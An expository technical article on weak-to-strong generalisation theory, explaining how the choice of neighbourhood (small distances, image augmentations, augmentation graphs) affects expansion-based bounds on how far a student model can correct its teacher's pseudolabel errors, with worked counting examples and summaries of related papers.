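# Choosing the neighbourhood in weak-to-strong error bounds: augmentations, augmentation graphs, paraphrases and embedding distance

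## What a neighbourhood has to do in a proof that a student corrects its teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model becomes more accurate than the teacher whose labels it learned from. The teacher may be a small language model, or something as crude as a keyword rule. It gives each unlabelled example a pseudolabel, which is a guess at the true label and is sometimes wrong. The student, usually a larger model with extensive pretraining, then trains only on these pseudolabels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on the labels of a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered half of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with true labels.

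Training does not reward a student for correcting its teacher. The student is scored on its agreement with the teacher, so a student that copies every pseudolabel, mistakes included, gets a perfect score. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fitting should lead to perfect imitation and recover none of the gap. In their experiments, students' agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is only possible if the students repeated some of its errors. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students much larger than their teacher often gained accuracy at first and then lost it before completing one pass through the data.

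*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse case in school mathematics. Llama 3 70B, trained on the answers of the 8B version, recovered only 7% of the gap on the benchmark GSM8K. It recovered almost 99% when the researchers kept only the questions that the small model answered consistently over ten attempts. The wrong labels seem to have caused most of the shortfall, although the filter also changed which questions the student saw. In the OpenAI experiments, however, larger students repeated the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

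Some theorists credit early stopping with making the teacher's errors harder to fit than the truth, while others credit regularisation or the student's greater capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a limited number of pseudolabels can be enough. In their linear regression, student and teacher have the same capacity, and the student outperforms the teacher exactly when the number of pseudolabels falls in an intermediate range. Above that range, the student inherits the teacher's noise.

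In expansion theorems, the student can correct its teacher because of how the data are arranged. If each wrongly labelled example sits among many correctly labelled ones, and the student treats similar examples alike, then it cannot learn the wrong label without worsening its fit to the correct ones. *Trust Functions* (2026), which presents a learned filter for unreliable pseudolabels, likewise states that the teacher's errors propagate unless the geometry of the data lets the student correct them reliably. This explanation does not require pseudolabels to be scarce, but it does require a definition of "similar", which the theorems do not supply. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove their results for any definition of a neighbour, so anyone applying them has to find one that satisfies their conditions.

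### Good points, bad points and their neighbours

In the running example of Lang and colleagues, the teacher labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. A review that praises an "incredible" performance gets the right pseudolabel and is a good point, while one that complains of an "incredible" waste of two hours gets the wrong pseudolabel and is a bad point. The teacher gives the same review the same wrong label every time, so the usual theories of label noise, in which a random process corrupts the labels, do not describe its errors.

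Two students can learn different things from this teacher. A bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order, can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It then reproduces the rule exactly, including its mistakes, and has no basis for a prediction where the rule abstains. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on fixed embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained model assigns to its inputs. With embeddings from SentenceBERT, a model pretrained to represent sentence meaning, such a probe can do better than the rule. A theory that ignores the student's model class would make the same prediction for both students.

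The theory requires a neighbourhood N(x) for every example x, the set of examples that count as its neighbours. The relation must be symmetric, so if review A is a neighbour of review B because it paraphrases B, then B is also a neighbour of A. The neighbourhood N(U) of a set U contains the neighbours of all its members.

*Expansion* compares two shares. Let B be the bad points of one class and A its good points, and let U be some of the bad points. Expansion with factor c requires

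P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B).

The right side has the share of bad points that are in U, and the left side has the share of good points that have a neighbour in U. Suppose a class has 20 bad points and 80 good ones, and let U contain 10 of the bad points, or half. If 24 of the good points, or 30%, have a neighbour in U, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The factor c has to hold for every relevant U, so the set with the lowest ratio determines it. The definition has a second parameter, q, which exempts very small sets. Only sets that make up more than a share q of B have to expand, so with q = 0.1 in this class, one or two bad points can have no good neighbours.

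*Separation* means that neighbours almost always have the same true label. Swapping "film" for "movie" in a review keeps its label, but deleting "not" may reverse it, so a neighbourhood that allows such deletions joins positive reviews to negative ones. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) assume separation explicitly in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, with a small number μ bounding the share of examples that violate it. Its role is less explicit in the theorems of Lang and colleagues. They count neighbours only within a class, so links between classes never help. Such links do hurt, because a student that labels both ends correctly has to give two neighbours different labels.

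That last requirement, that the student should give neighbours the same label, is *robustness*. A student is adversarially robust at x if it gives every neighbour of x the label it gives x. One paraphrase labelled differently among thousands is enough to violate this condition, and ordinary training gives no reason to expect it to hold. Average-case robustness is weaker and requires only that most examples get the same label as most of their neighbours. If a student gives different labels to the two examples in 1% of randomly drawn neighbour pairs, then by Markov's inequality at most 10% of examples have more than a tenth of their neighbours labelled differently from them.

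Requiring only average-case robustness of the student means assuming more about the data. In the earlier example of ten bad points with 24 good neighbours, 20 of the 24 might be linked to the bad points only by very unlikely paraphrases, which together carry only 5% of the link weight. A student with average-case robustness may break all of those links, leaving the ten bad points with four effective good neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore require *robust expansion*, meaning that the neighbourhood must stay large even after the removal of any small fraction of the link weight.

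### Counting disagreements in a class of 100

Counting examples is the easiest way to see why these conditions should lead to correction. Suppose a class in a two-label problem has 100 examples and the teacher gets 20 of them wrong, so its error rate in the class is α = 0.2.

One possible student corrects everything. It disagrees with the teacher on the 20 bad points and nowhere else, which makes 20 disagreements.

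Another student keeps ten of the errors and corrects the other ten. It agrees with the teacher on the ten it keeps, so it has ten fewer disagreements on the errors than the student that corrects everything. But suppose this student is robust at those ten points, and that they have g good neighbours between them. It must then give all g neighbours the wrong label too. The teacher labelled them correctly, so the student disagrees with the teacher on each one. Its total is 10 + g disagreements, ten from the errors it corrected and g from the good neighbours.

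The student that corrects everything fits the pseudolabels better exactly when 10 + g > 20, or g > 10. In terms of expansion, the ten kept errors are half of the bad points and their neighbours are a share g/80 of the good points. The ratio is therefore (g/80)/(1/2) = g/40, so g > 10 is equivalent to c > 0.25.

The number 0.25 is the ratio of bad points to good points, 20/80, or α/(1−α) in general. The same argument works if the student keeps k errors instead of ten. If the neighbourhood gives each kept set a ratio of exactly c, the student also gets 4ck good points wrong, so it disagrees with the teacher on 20 − k + 4ck examples.

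| Errors the student keeps | Disagreements if c = 0.1 | Disagreements if c = 0.25 | Disagreements if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 40 |

With c = 0.1, keeping any of the teacher's errors lowers the student's overall disagreement with the teacher, so the best-fitting student keeps them all. With c = 0.5, keeping any error raises that disagreement. The student is still trained only to agree with the teacher, but the best overall agreement now requires disagreeing with the teacher on the bad points.

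The higher the teacher's error rate, the better connected the class must be. The threshold is about 0.05 at an error rate of 5% and 0.67 at 40%. At 50% it reaches 1 and the argument fails, because when U is the whole set of bad points, the right-hand share is 100% and the left-hand share cannot exceed it. Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher is right more often than wrong in every class.

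Wei and colleagues and Lang and colleagues both use this reasoning in their proofs, in somewhat different forms. Wei and colleagues argue by contradiction that if the student kept too many of the teacher's errors, the good neighbours of those errors would push the student's disagreement with the teacher above the level it reached. Their proof requires more expansion than the counting argument does. Lang and colleagues also have a bound that uses expansion from good points to bad ones and can hold with less expansion.

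The count assumes, among other things, that the g neighbours belong to the same class as the mislabelled point. Suppose a negative review with a positive pseudolabel has a neighbour that is truly positive and that the teacher labelled correctly. A robust student can call both positive and agree with the teacher on both, so the neighbour doesn't help correct the teacher's mistake. A large neighbourhood that mixes classes is therefore less useful than its size suggests.

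The student must also be robust at the teacher's errors that it copies. Where it is not robust, it can copy an error and still agree with the teacher on neighbouring points that the teacher labels correctly. If it can do this at all 20 bad points, it matches the teacher everywhere and the proof fails. The bag-of-words student that copies the keyword rule can do this when the neighbours are paraphrases. If the complaint about an incredible waste of time is reworded to say "horrible" instead, the student changes its answer from positive to negative. Because it treats the two versions differently, it can keep the teacher's error on the first and still match the teacher's correct label on the second.

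The student's class must also contain a model that corrects all of the teacher's mistakes, or something close to it. If no model in the class can label the examples well, it doesn't matter that such a model would have fit better.

Much the same mechanism applies when the teacher abstains, with the unlabelled examples taking the place of the bad points. A robust student that is wrong on an unlabelled review is also wrong on its good neighbours, and the review has no pseudolabel for the student to match by being wrong. Training on reviews that contain one of two words can therefore constrain what a student does with reviews that contain neither.

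### Only some sets of mistakes have to expand

Requiring every set of bad points to expand is a strong condition. Twenty bad points have 1,048,576 subsets, and some of these will usually have hardly any good neighbours. For example, a few unusual reviews might resemble nothing else in the data. The threshold q exempts only the smallest of these sets.

Most of these sets do not matter, because no student would make exactly those mistakes. Suppose the student's model class is so restricted that it can learn only a cut-off on a fixed score, and it calls every review above the cut-off positive. Among 20 truly positive reviews with wrong pseudolabels, it can be wrong on none, the lowest-scoring one, the lowest two, and so on, which makes 21 possible sets out of more than a million. If the student gets an eccentric review in the middle of the ranking wrong, it also gets every lower-scoring one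 wrong, and those may have plenty of good neighbours.

A student's *mistake set* is the set of examples it would get wrong. Lang and colleagues' theorems require expansion only for mistake sets that some student in the model class can produce, after removing the points where that student is not robust. For the bound that runs from good points to bad ones, the sets that have to expand are instead the ones the student gets right. Whether expansion holds therefore depends on both the data and the student. The same reviews with the same neighbours may expand for a linear probe, which can divide the data in relatively few ways, but not for a network flexible enough to pick out any small set of reviews.

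### Two neighbourhoods that prove nothing

Since the theorems accept any neighbourhood, they accept useless ones, and the two extremes fail for opposite reasons.

If N(x) contains only x itself, separation is perfect, because an example always has the same true label as itself, and every student is robust, including one that copies the teacher. But a bad point now has no good neighbours. In the class of 100, g is zero no matter which errors the student keeps, c is zero, and the student fits the pseudolabels best by keeping all 20 errors.

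Now let N(x) be the whole class of x. A single kept error has all 80 good points as neighbours, so every set expands as much as possible. Separation is again perfect. But a student that is robust on this neighbourhood gives one label to the entire class, so it must already have sorted the examples into their true classes before using the teacher's labels. The pseudolabels are then needed only to match names to classes. This match is easily determined when the teacher is right on 80 of 100 examples, because the right name disagrees with 20 pseudolabels and the wrong one with 80. The theorem still holds, but it assumes nearly everything one wanted to conclude. Building this neighbourhood would also require the true labels.

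Useful neighbourhoods lie between these extremes, as in co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proposed in 1998. Each example in co-training has two separate descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the links that point to it. The teacher is given only the words and the student only the links. Lang and colleagues call two pages neighbours if they have the same links. Every possible student is then robust, because it cannot tell neighbours apart.

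Co-training gets expansion by assuming that a page's words and links are independent given its true class. Whether the teacher erred on a page depends on the words, so within a class it is unrelated to the links. If a student that classifies pages by their links is wrong on half of the pages the teacher got wrong, it must also be wrong on half of those the teacher got right. In the class of 100, the student then keeps ten of the teacher's errors and adds 40 of its own. It disagrees with the teacher on 50 pages, whereas correcting every error would mean disagreeing on 20. The factor c is exactly 1. Neither robustness nor expansion presupposes the answer here, because the argument relies on the independence of the two descriptions. That is a strong assumption, though, and a single photograph or review does not come with two independent descriptions.

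### Three tests for a proposed neighbourhood

The count requires three things of a neighbourhood. It must expand, so that the mistake sets the student could produce have enough good neighbours. It must keep labels, so that those neighbours belong to the same class. Finally, the student must be able to be robust on it without that robustness already amounting to knowledge of the classes.

Enlarging a neighbourhood helps with some of these tests and hurts with others. Adding neighbours can only increase the number of good points that a given set of bad points reaches. But each added neighbour may belong to another class, and it is one more example on which the student has to give the same answer. The two useless extremes result from satisfying one side of this trade-off completely and ignoring the other. A high measured value of c is therefore not very informative by itself, since anyone can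 raise c by counting more examples as neighbours.

Separation depends only on the data, but expansion also depends on the student through its mistake sets, and robustness depends entirely on the student. Based on their theory, Lang and colleagues therefore advise choosing a neighbourhood and a student model class that expand as a pair, then looking for the student in that class that best fits the pseudolabels while staying as robust as possible. For example, paraphrases of film reviews may pass all three tests for a linear probe on SentenceBERT embeddings, which tend to place a sentence and its rewording close together, but fail the robustness test for a bag-of-words model that relies on two words.

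## Image neighbourhoods from small distances and augmentations

The obvious first candidates for an image's neighbours are near-identical images, since a very slight change to every pixel should not alter what a photograph shows. An augmentation, such as a crop, a flip or a colour shift, can change the pixels a lot but should still keep the label. Wei and colleagues combine small distances and augmentations in one definition of a neighbourhood.

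### Linking two images through their augmentations

The definition starts with a set of augmentations and a small radius r. For an image x, B(x) contains every point within distance r of some augmentation of x:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some augmentation T}

The distance is Euclidean and treats an image as a long list of pixel values. Two images are neighbours when their sets overlap:

N(x) = {x′ : B(x) ∩ B(x′) ≠ ∅}

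Without augmentations, B(x) is a ball of radius r around x, and two images are neighbours if they lie within 2r of each other. With augmentations, neighbours can be much further apart. For example, no crop or colour shift turns a photograph of a red car in a street into one of a blue car in a showroom, but a tight crop of each may show little more than a black tyre. If the two crops are within 2r of each other, some point is within r of both, so the photographs are neighbours.

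The tyre example comes from *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025), which uses it to explain how augmentation connects different images of one class. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the distance between the closest crops of two such images. A small enough crop shows only one kind of surface, so it differs from the closest crop of another image in the class by only about as much as pixel values vary within that surface.

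Suppose the student gives every point in B(x) the same label as x, and every point in B(x′) the same label as x′. If some z lies in both sets, x and x′ both share its label. The student can therefore give two different photographs the same label even though training compares each image only with altered versions of itself.

Adding stronger augmentations enlarges B(x), so it can only add neighbours and raise the expansion factor c. Wei and colleagues suggest this is one reason aggressive augmentation helps image models that learn without labels. But it can also weaken separation, which they measure by the share μ of examples for which some point in B(x) has a different true label. For example, a crop that shows only a tyre can make two cars neighbours, but it can also make a car and a truck neighbours.

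Zhang and colleagues conclude from theory and experiments that augmentations must be strong to link different images of one class, which helps later classification, but that overly strong ones can make crops from different classes overlap. The best strength may therefore lie in the middle. In *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026), a study of image models trained without labels, nearest-neighbour classification was most accurate at a crop scale of 0.40 and got worse as the crops overlapped more.

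### The conditions and the bound

Wei and colleagues say that a class has (a, c)-expansion if every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class satisfies

P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1),

where both probabilities are shares of the class. This c is on a different scale from the one in the previous section, which compared a share of the good points with a share of the bad points. Here N(V) includes V itself, so c = 1 means no expansion at all. The condition also covers every small set, whether or not any student could produce it as a mistake set.

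Their theorem on pseudolabels requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class, and c to exceed 3 for sets up to the size of the teacher's worst mistake share. The student must minimise a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and the share of examples on which it is not robust. Its error is then at most

2/(c−1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c−1) × μ.

The class of 100 with 20 bad points shows where the first term comes from. Let c = 5, and suppose a robust student keeps k of the teacher's errors. These k points have at least 5k neighbours in their class, counting themselves. In the worst case, all 20 bad points are among them, which leaves at least 5k − 20 good neighbours. The student gets those wrong too, so it disagrees with the teacher on them. It also disagrees on the 20 − k errors it corrects, which makes at least 4k disagreements.

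A student that corrects everything disagrees with the teacher on 20 points, so a student that fits the pseudolabels at least as well can keep at most five of the teacher's errors. If it keeps five, it disagrees with the teacher on the 15 it corrects, so it can disagree on at most five good points. It therefore makes at most ten mistakes, half as many as the teacher, which matches 2/(c−1) = 1/2.

The bound requires c > 3 because at c = 3 the factor 2/(c−1) equals 1, which guarantees no improvement. This requirement also explains the limit of one third, since a set that makes up a third of a class cannot grow more than threefold. More generally, the c in the bound cannot exceed 1 divided by the teacher's error in its worst class. The table shows the best possible guarantees for a teacher with equal error in every class.

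| Teacher's error | Largest possible c | Bound if μ = 0 | Bound if μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 25.7% | 28.6% |

For an accurate teacher, separation matters more than expansion. If the teacher's error is 5% and μ, the share of examples with label-changing augmentations, is 1%, the μ term makes up most of the bound. The factor on μ is always above 2, so once μ reaches half the teacher's error, the bound exceeds that error and no longer guarantees that the student improves on the teacher.

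Wei and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition, *additive expansion*, which concerns only subsets of the bad points. Every sufficiently large subset must have more good neighbours in its class than members, by a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, this is the condition g > 10 from the earlier count of ten kept errors. Additive expansion doesn't assume the worst case, in which the neighbours of the kept errors include all the other bad points.

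### Expansion when no two examples are close

A class can expand even though its examples in any realistic dataset are far apart. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with variance 1/d in every direction, there are no augmentations, and r = 1/(2√d). For d = 10,000, the standard deviation in any one direction is 0.01 and r is 0.005, so two points are neighbours if they are within 0.01 of each other. Because small deviations in 10,000 directions add up, two random points of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, or 140 times the neighbour distance.

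The class nevertheless has (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces grow least among sets of the same probability. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, and it has probability 0.5 if the cut goes through the centre. Moving that cut outwards by 0.01, which is one standard deviation, raises the probability to 0.84, a factor of 1.68. Smaller sets grow by a larger factor, for example from 0.3 to at least 0.68.

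An expansion factor of 1.5 is too small for the pseudolabel theorem. Tripling the radius gives (0.16, 6)-expansion, because a set of probability 0.16 then grows to about 0.98. If the teacher mislabels 16% of each class, the first term of the bound is two fifths of that error rate, or 6.4%.

At the original radius, separation holds for all but a tiny share of examples once the class centres are a small multiple of √(log d)/√d apart, which is about 0.03 in this example. Points are typically 1.4 apart, so with such a small gap between centres, the distance between two sampled points gives almost no information about whether they share a class.

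In this example, expansion holds for the *population*, meaning everything the distribution could produce, but not for the training set. In a sample of any realistic size, no two points are within 0.01 of each other, so every neighbourhood contains one training example and c is 1. Finding no close pairs in an image dataset is therefore not evidence against expansion. A method that looks for neighbours within the sample would need a number of examples exponential in the dimension. A neural network can work with far fewer, because it learns a rule that also applies between the samples. Wei and colleagues show that if the network fits the pseudolabels and is robust on the training set with a large enough margin, both properties carry over to the population, with a sample size polynomial in the relevant quantities. This guarantee does not cover a network that is robust only around its training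 points.

A second example covers curved classes, since photographs do not form Gaussian clouds. A generator turns a Gaussian vector with d entries, which might represent pose and lighting, into an image with many more pixels. The generator may bend the space, but it may stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most κ. With radius κ/(2√d), the class again has (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Two vectors within 1/√d of each other produce images within κ/√d of each other, so neighbouring vectors always produce neighbouring images.

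The radius in this manifold example depends on d, the number of underlying factors, and not on the number of pixels. It stays small compared with the images as long as κ is well below the fourth root of d, which is 10 for d = 10,000. The example establishes only expansion, and separation remains an assumption. The example also makes each class a single connected piece. If a class consists of two groups with no links between them, such as white swans and black swans, and the teacher mislabels the whole smaller group, that group has no good neighbours and the argument fails.

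### A test with generated images

Testing expansion on the population requires more than a fixed dataset, so Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a pretrained image generator, as the population. They sampled 128 × 128 images from ten superclasses (dog, bird, insect, monkey, car, cat, truck, fruit, fungus and boat). A classifier trained on 1,000 images per superclass reached 93.74% validation accuracy, so its mistake set had probability 0.0626.

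They then took 200 images from each superclass and searched for a misclassified neighbour of each. They started from the vector that had generated the image and adjusted it over 2,000 gradient steps, aiming for an output that was close to the original but misclassified. For 20% of the images, this produced a misclassified image within a distance of 19.765. With r set to half that distance and no augmentations, the mistake set of probability 0.0626 has a neighbourhood of probability 0.2.

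Wei and colleagues describe this distance as an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. That number equals the squared distance divided by the 16,384 pixels, so it appears to be an average squared change. If the distance were spread evenly over the three colour values of every pixel, each value would change by about 0.09. Wei and colleagues inspected the neighbours by eye and found them very similar to the originals.

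The ratio 0.2/0.0626 is about 3.2, just above the required 3. The neighbourhood includes the mistake set itself, so its correctly classified images have a probability of about 0.14, more than twice that of the mistake set. The additive condition therefore holds comfortably for the set as a whole. The search may have missed some neighbours, in which case the true neighbourhood is larger.

In the second half of the test, the classifier served as the teacher and labelled 10,000 new images per superclass. A new classifier was trained on these pseudolabels, with a penalty for changing its prediction when an image changes slightly. Accuracy rose to 95.69%, with nearly a third fewer errors than the teacher. The new classifier was also right on 67.27% of the neighbours from the search that the teacher had misclassified, excluding those less than a distance of 1 from their original. It was more likely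 to correct neighbours closer to their originals.

This pattern fits the theory, but there is another possible explanation. The search changed images just enough to fool one classifier, so any newly trained classifier might get many of them right, especially those changed the least. The test did not include a student trained on the same pseudolabels without the penalty, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

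The expansion measurement covers one mistake set, while the definition requires every small set to expand. Half of the classifier's errors might have few good neighbours even if the whole set has many. The images also come from BigGAN, which resembles the manifold example by design because it turns similar vectors into similar images. Real photographs may have gaps between them that BigGAN fills in. The test used plain distance, so it provides no evidence about neighbourhoods built from crops or colour shifts.

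### Augmentations that change the label

Whether an augmentation keeps labels depends on the task. Random cropping is one of the most useful augmentations for image models, but it often removes the object. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) drew a million pairs of random crops from ImageNet photographs and used a pretrained classifier to check whether both crops showed the same thing. When crops could be as small as 8% of the image, a standard setting, about 15% of the pairs did not match. For example, one crop might show a hedgehog and the other only grass.

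If two crops of a photograph have different labels, at least one of them differs from the photograph's own label. The result, taken at face value, therefore means that at least 15% of images violate separation. With c = 5, that alone adds 37.5 percentage points to the error bound. The true share could well be higher, since μ includes every image with even one permitted crop that changes its label. Some mismatches are probably classifier mistakes, but the worst-case theorem is still of little use with standard crops.

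Cropping can still help in practice. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) shows random crops that remove the finding that determines the label, such as fluid around the lung, yet cropping was the most effective augmentation in the standard set for both tasks that depended on such findings. These experiments used crops to pretrain a model, not to correct a teacher, but they suggest that a student can tolerate some label-changing links. Unlike a worst-case theory, a theory that counts how often such links occur can reflect this.

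*IPF-RDA* (2025) notes that random erasing can delete the object of interest, and that mixing two images can produce a label that refers mainly to an object no longer in the picture. The damage depends on how strong the change is. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) draw on studies in which people recognise moderately covered objects well, but approach chance accuracy as more of the object is hidden. They lowered the confidence of the training label as distortion increased. This made stronger random erasing usable, but the benefit vanished when they combined many kinds of augmentation.

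Colour matters for some labels and not for others. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), shifting the colours of the pictured object lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 95.7% to 83.1% on flower species, but only from 96.7% to 90.1% on dog breeds. These drops show that the model relied on colour, but not that the true label changed. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which robot models trained with indiscriminate colour changes withstood a spotlight attack when colour was irrelevant to the task, but did poorly when the instruction depended on an object's colour. For a task like "pick up the red block", a colour shift makes neighbours of images from different classes.

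Flips and rotations are harmless for most photographs of animals but harmful for writing. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, and *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) also lists 2 and 5 among the digits that people and models may confuse after rotation. Flips mirror printed text, so *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) includes a comparison without flips.

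Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that only look similar when rotated, since classifiers can still tell them apart. But if a rotated 6 is within 2r of a 9, the two are neighbours, so separation still fails here.

Their paper also offers a way to check an augmentation before using it. To check rotation, one model predicts the label from an image's orientation alone, and another does the same after random rotation has destroyed the original orientation. If the first does much better, orientation carries information about the label that rotation would discard. The check requires some true labels, which may be scarce when a weak teacher is the main source of labels.

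An augmentation that preserves every image's true label may still do little against a teacher's errors. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (2026) reports that augmentation brings no significant improvement, and sometimes hurts, when wrong labels depend on what the images show. A teacher's errors tend to follow this pattern. If the teacher mislabels nearly all black swans, most neighbours of a mislabelled black swan are also mislabelled, and making the student consistent among them reinforces the error.

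### The same neighbourhood in federated learning

*COSMOS* (Rachmut, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to federated learning, in which many clients train models on private data. The clients label a shared pool of public images, and a server groups similar clients and trains a larger model for each group on the averaged pseudolabels. The guarantee relies on the theorem of Wei and colleagues, so it also requires teacher error of at most a third and c above 3.

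It also needs extra expansion to cover differences between the public and private images. Two factors, w₁ and w₂, bound how far the two image densities differ in each direction, and c must exceed 2w₁w₂ + 1. If both factors are 1.5, c must exceed 5.5. Since c cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate, this rules out teachers with more than about 18% error.

Rachmut and colleagues copy the definitions of B(x) and N(x) and mention image translations and rotations as example augmentations, but give no sizes or angles. They list no augmentations in their experimental details and do not measure expansion. They also define robustness over all of N(x) instead of B(x), so the true label must stay constant over a wider region.

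In training, a penalty compares each image with a finite sample of its neighbours, which they suggest finding by rejection sampling, where candidates are drawn and only those that qualify are kept. In the Gaussian example, natural candidates would almost never qualify, for the same reason that training points have no neighbours among themselves. Altered copies of the image would be easier to obtain.

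The method works well in the experiments, but the theory cannot explain all of the gains. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, COSMOS reached 44.3% accuracy in the main comparison, against 34.5% for the best competing method. Its error was therefore 55.7%, far above the one-third limit in the theory. The best weight for the consistency penalty was 5, whereas the weight in the theorem is always below 2.

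Their tests also include EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters. Rotation is risky there because a large enough turn makes a 6 into a 9, an M into a W or an N into a Z. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026), which uses the letters from EMNIST, limits rotation to 10 degrees in either direction and shifts to two pixels, and uses no flips. The definition in COSMOS permits a neighbourhood with those limits, which could plausibly preserve labels, but it also permits one that allows every rotation, which would not.

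## Augmentation graphs: counting how strongly examples are linked

Under the previous section's definition, two examples either are neighbours or are not, so a very rare crop that makes a cat a neighbour of a truck counts against separation as much as a crop that appears half the time. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces this yes-or-no definition with a probability. The paper studies contrastive learning, which pretrains a model without labels by teaching it to give similar embeddings to two augmentations of the same image and dissimilar embeddings to augmentations of unrelated images.

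### Edges as probabilities

The vertices of the *augmentation graph* are augmented examples, such as individual crops, and not the original photographs. To get the weight of the edge between x and x′, draw an original at random and augment it twice, independently. The weight is the probability that this yields x and then x′:

w(x, x′) = E[A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄)]

Here A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns the original x̄ into x, and the average is over all originals. The edge weights sum to 1, and those at x sum to w(x), the probability of drawing x as an augmented example.

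Suppose the data consist of two equally common photographs of cars. The first produces a view of the whole car 80% of the time and a crop of a tyre 20% of the time. The second produces a different full view 90% of the time and the same tyre crop 10% of the time. The edge between the first full view and the tyre crop then has weight 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the edge between the second full view and the tyre crop has weight 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045. No photograph produces both full views, so no edge joins them directly, but they are connected in two steps through the tyre crop. If the second photograph produced the tyre crop only 1% of the time, the weight of the second edge would fall to about 0.005, but the yes-or-no neighbourhood would stay the same.

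The graph covers the whole population of possible images, as in the Gaussian example of Wei and colleagues. HaoChen and colleagues stress that a graph built from the training set alone would have almost no edges.

### Conductance in a graph with six vertices

The *conductance* of a set S measures how poorly the set keeps to itself:

conductance(S) = (weight of the edges leaving S) / (total weight of the vertices in S)

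The conductance of a set S is the probability that, for an augmented example drawn from S, a second augmentation of the same original falls outside S. A set with conductance near zero is almost disconnected from the rest of the graph.

An augmentation graph might have six augmented examples, in two classes of three. Every pair within a class has an edge of weight 1, and one edge of weight 0.1 connects two bridge examples, one from each class. Each class has a total weight of 6.1, because its three internal edges count at both ends and the edge between the classes adds 0.1. Its conductance is 0.1/6.1, or about 0.016. Dividing every weight by 12.2, the total for both classes, would turn the weights into probabilities but leave the conductance unchanged, because it is a ratio.

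The *sparsest m-partition*, ρ_m, extends this to divisions into m groups. Each division's score is the highest conductance among its groups, and ρ_m is the lowest score over all possible divisions.

| Division of the six examples | Conductance of each group | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The two classes | 0.016, 0.016 | 0.016 |
| One class whole, the other split into its bridge example and the remaining pair | 0.016, 1, 0.5 | 1 |
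| The two bridge examples together, and the remaining pair of each class | 0.95, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95 |

The last row is the best division into three. Any group with a single example has conductance 1 here, because all its edges leave it. The two bridge examples together have a total weight of 4.2, of which 4 leaves the group, so ρ₃ is about 0.95. Since ρ₂ is only about 0.016, this jump indicates that the graph has exactly two clusters.

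### The guarantee for a linear probe

The guarantee combines ρ with a second quantity, α, which measures how often augmentation loses the label. It is the error rate of the best possible predictor that sees one augmented example and has to name the label of the original. (In the earlier sections α was the teacher's error rate, which is unrelated.) Suppose a model minimises a particular contrastive loss and its embeddings have k dimensions, at least twice the number of classes. Then the best linear probe on those embeddings has an error of at most about

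α / ρ²,

with ρ taken at k/2 groups, and with constants and a logarithmic factor in k left out. If the graph has m clusters and k is large enough, the relevant value is ρ_{m+1}, which is large when no cluster falls apart easily.

With α = 0.1% and ρ = 0.3, the expression comes to about 1.1%. With ρ = 0.03, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The links inside clusters therefore have to be much stronger than the confusion between classes. Because ρ is squared, even modestly weaker links inside a cluster make the expression much larger.

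Unlike the theorem of Wei and colleagues, the guarantee allows a class to consist of several disconnected clusters, such as white swans and black swans, provided the embedding has enough dimensions for all of them. The probe learns from true labels, so it can assign both clusters to "swan".

### How the loss finds the clusters

The *spectral contrastive loss* is

L(φ) = −2 E[φ(x) · φ(x⁺)] + E[(φ(x) · φ(x⁻))²],

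where x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same original, and x and x⁻ are independent draws. The first term rewards similar embeddings for x and x⁺. The second penalises embeddings of unrelated examples unless they are at right angles to each other.

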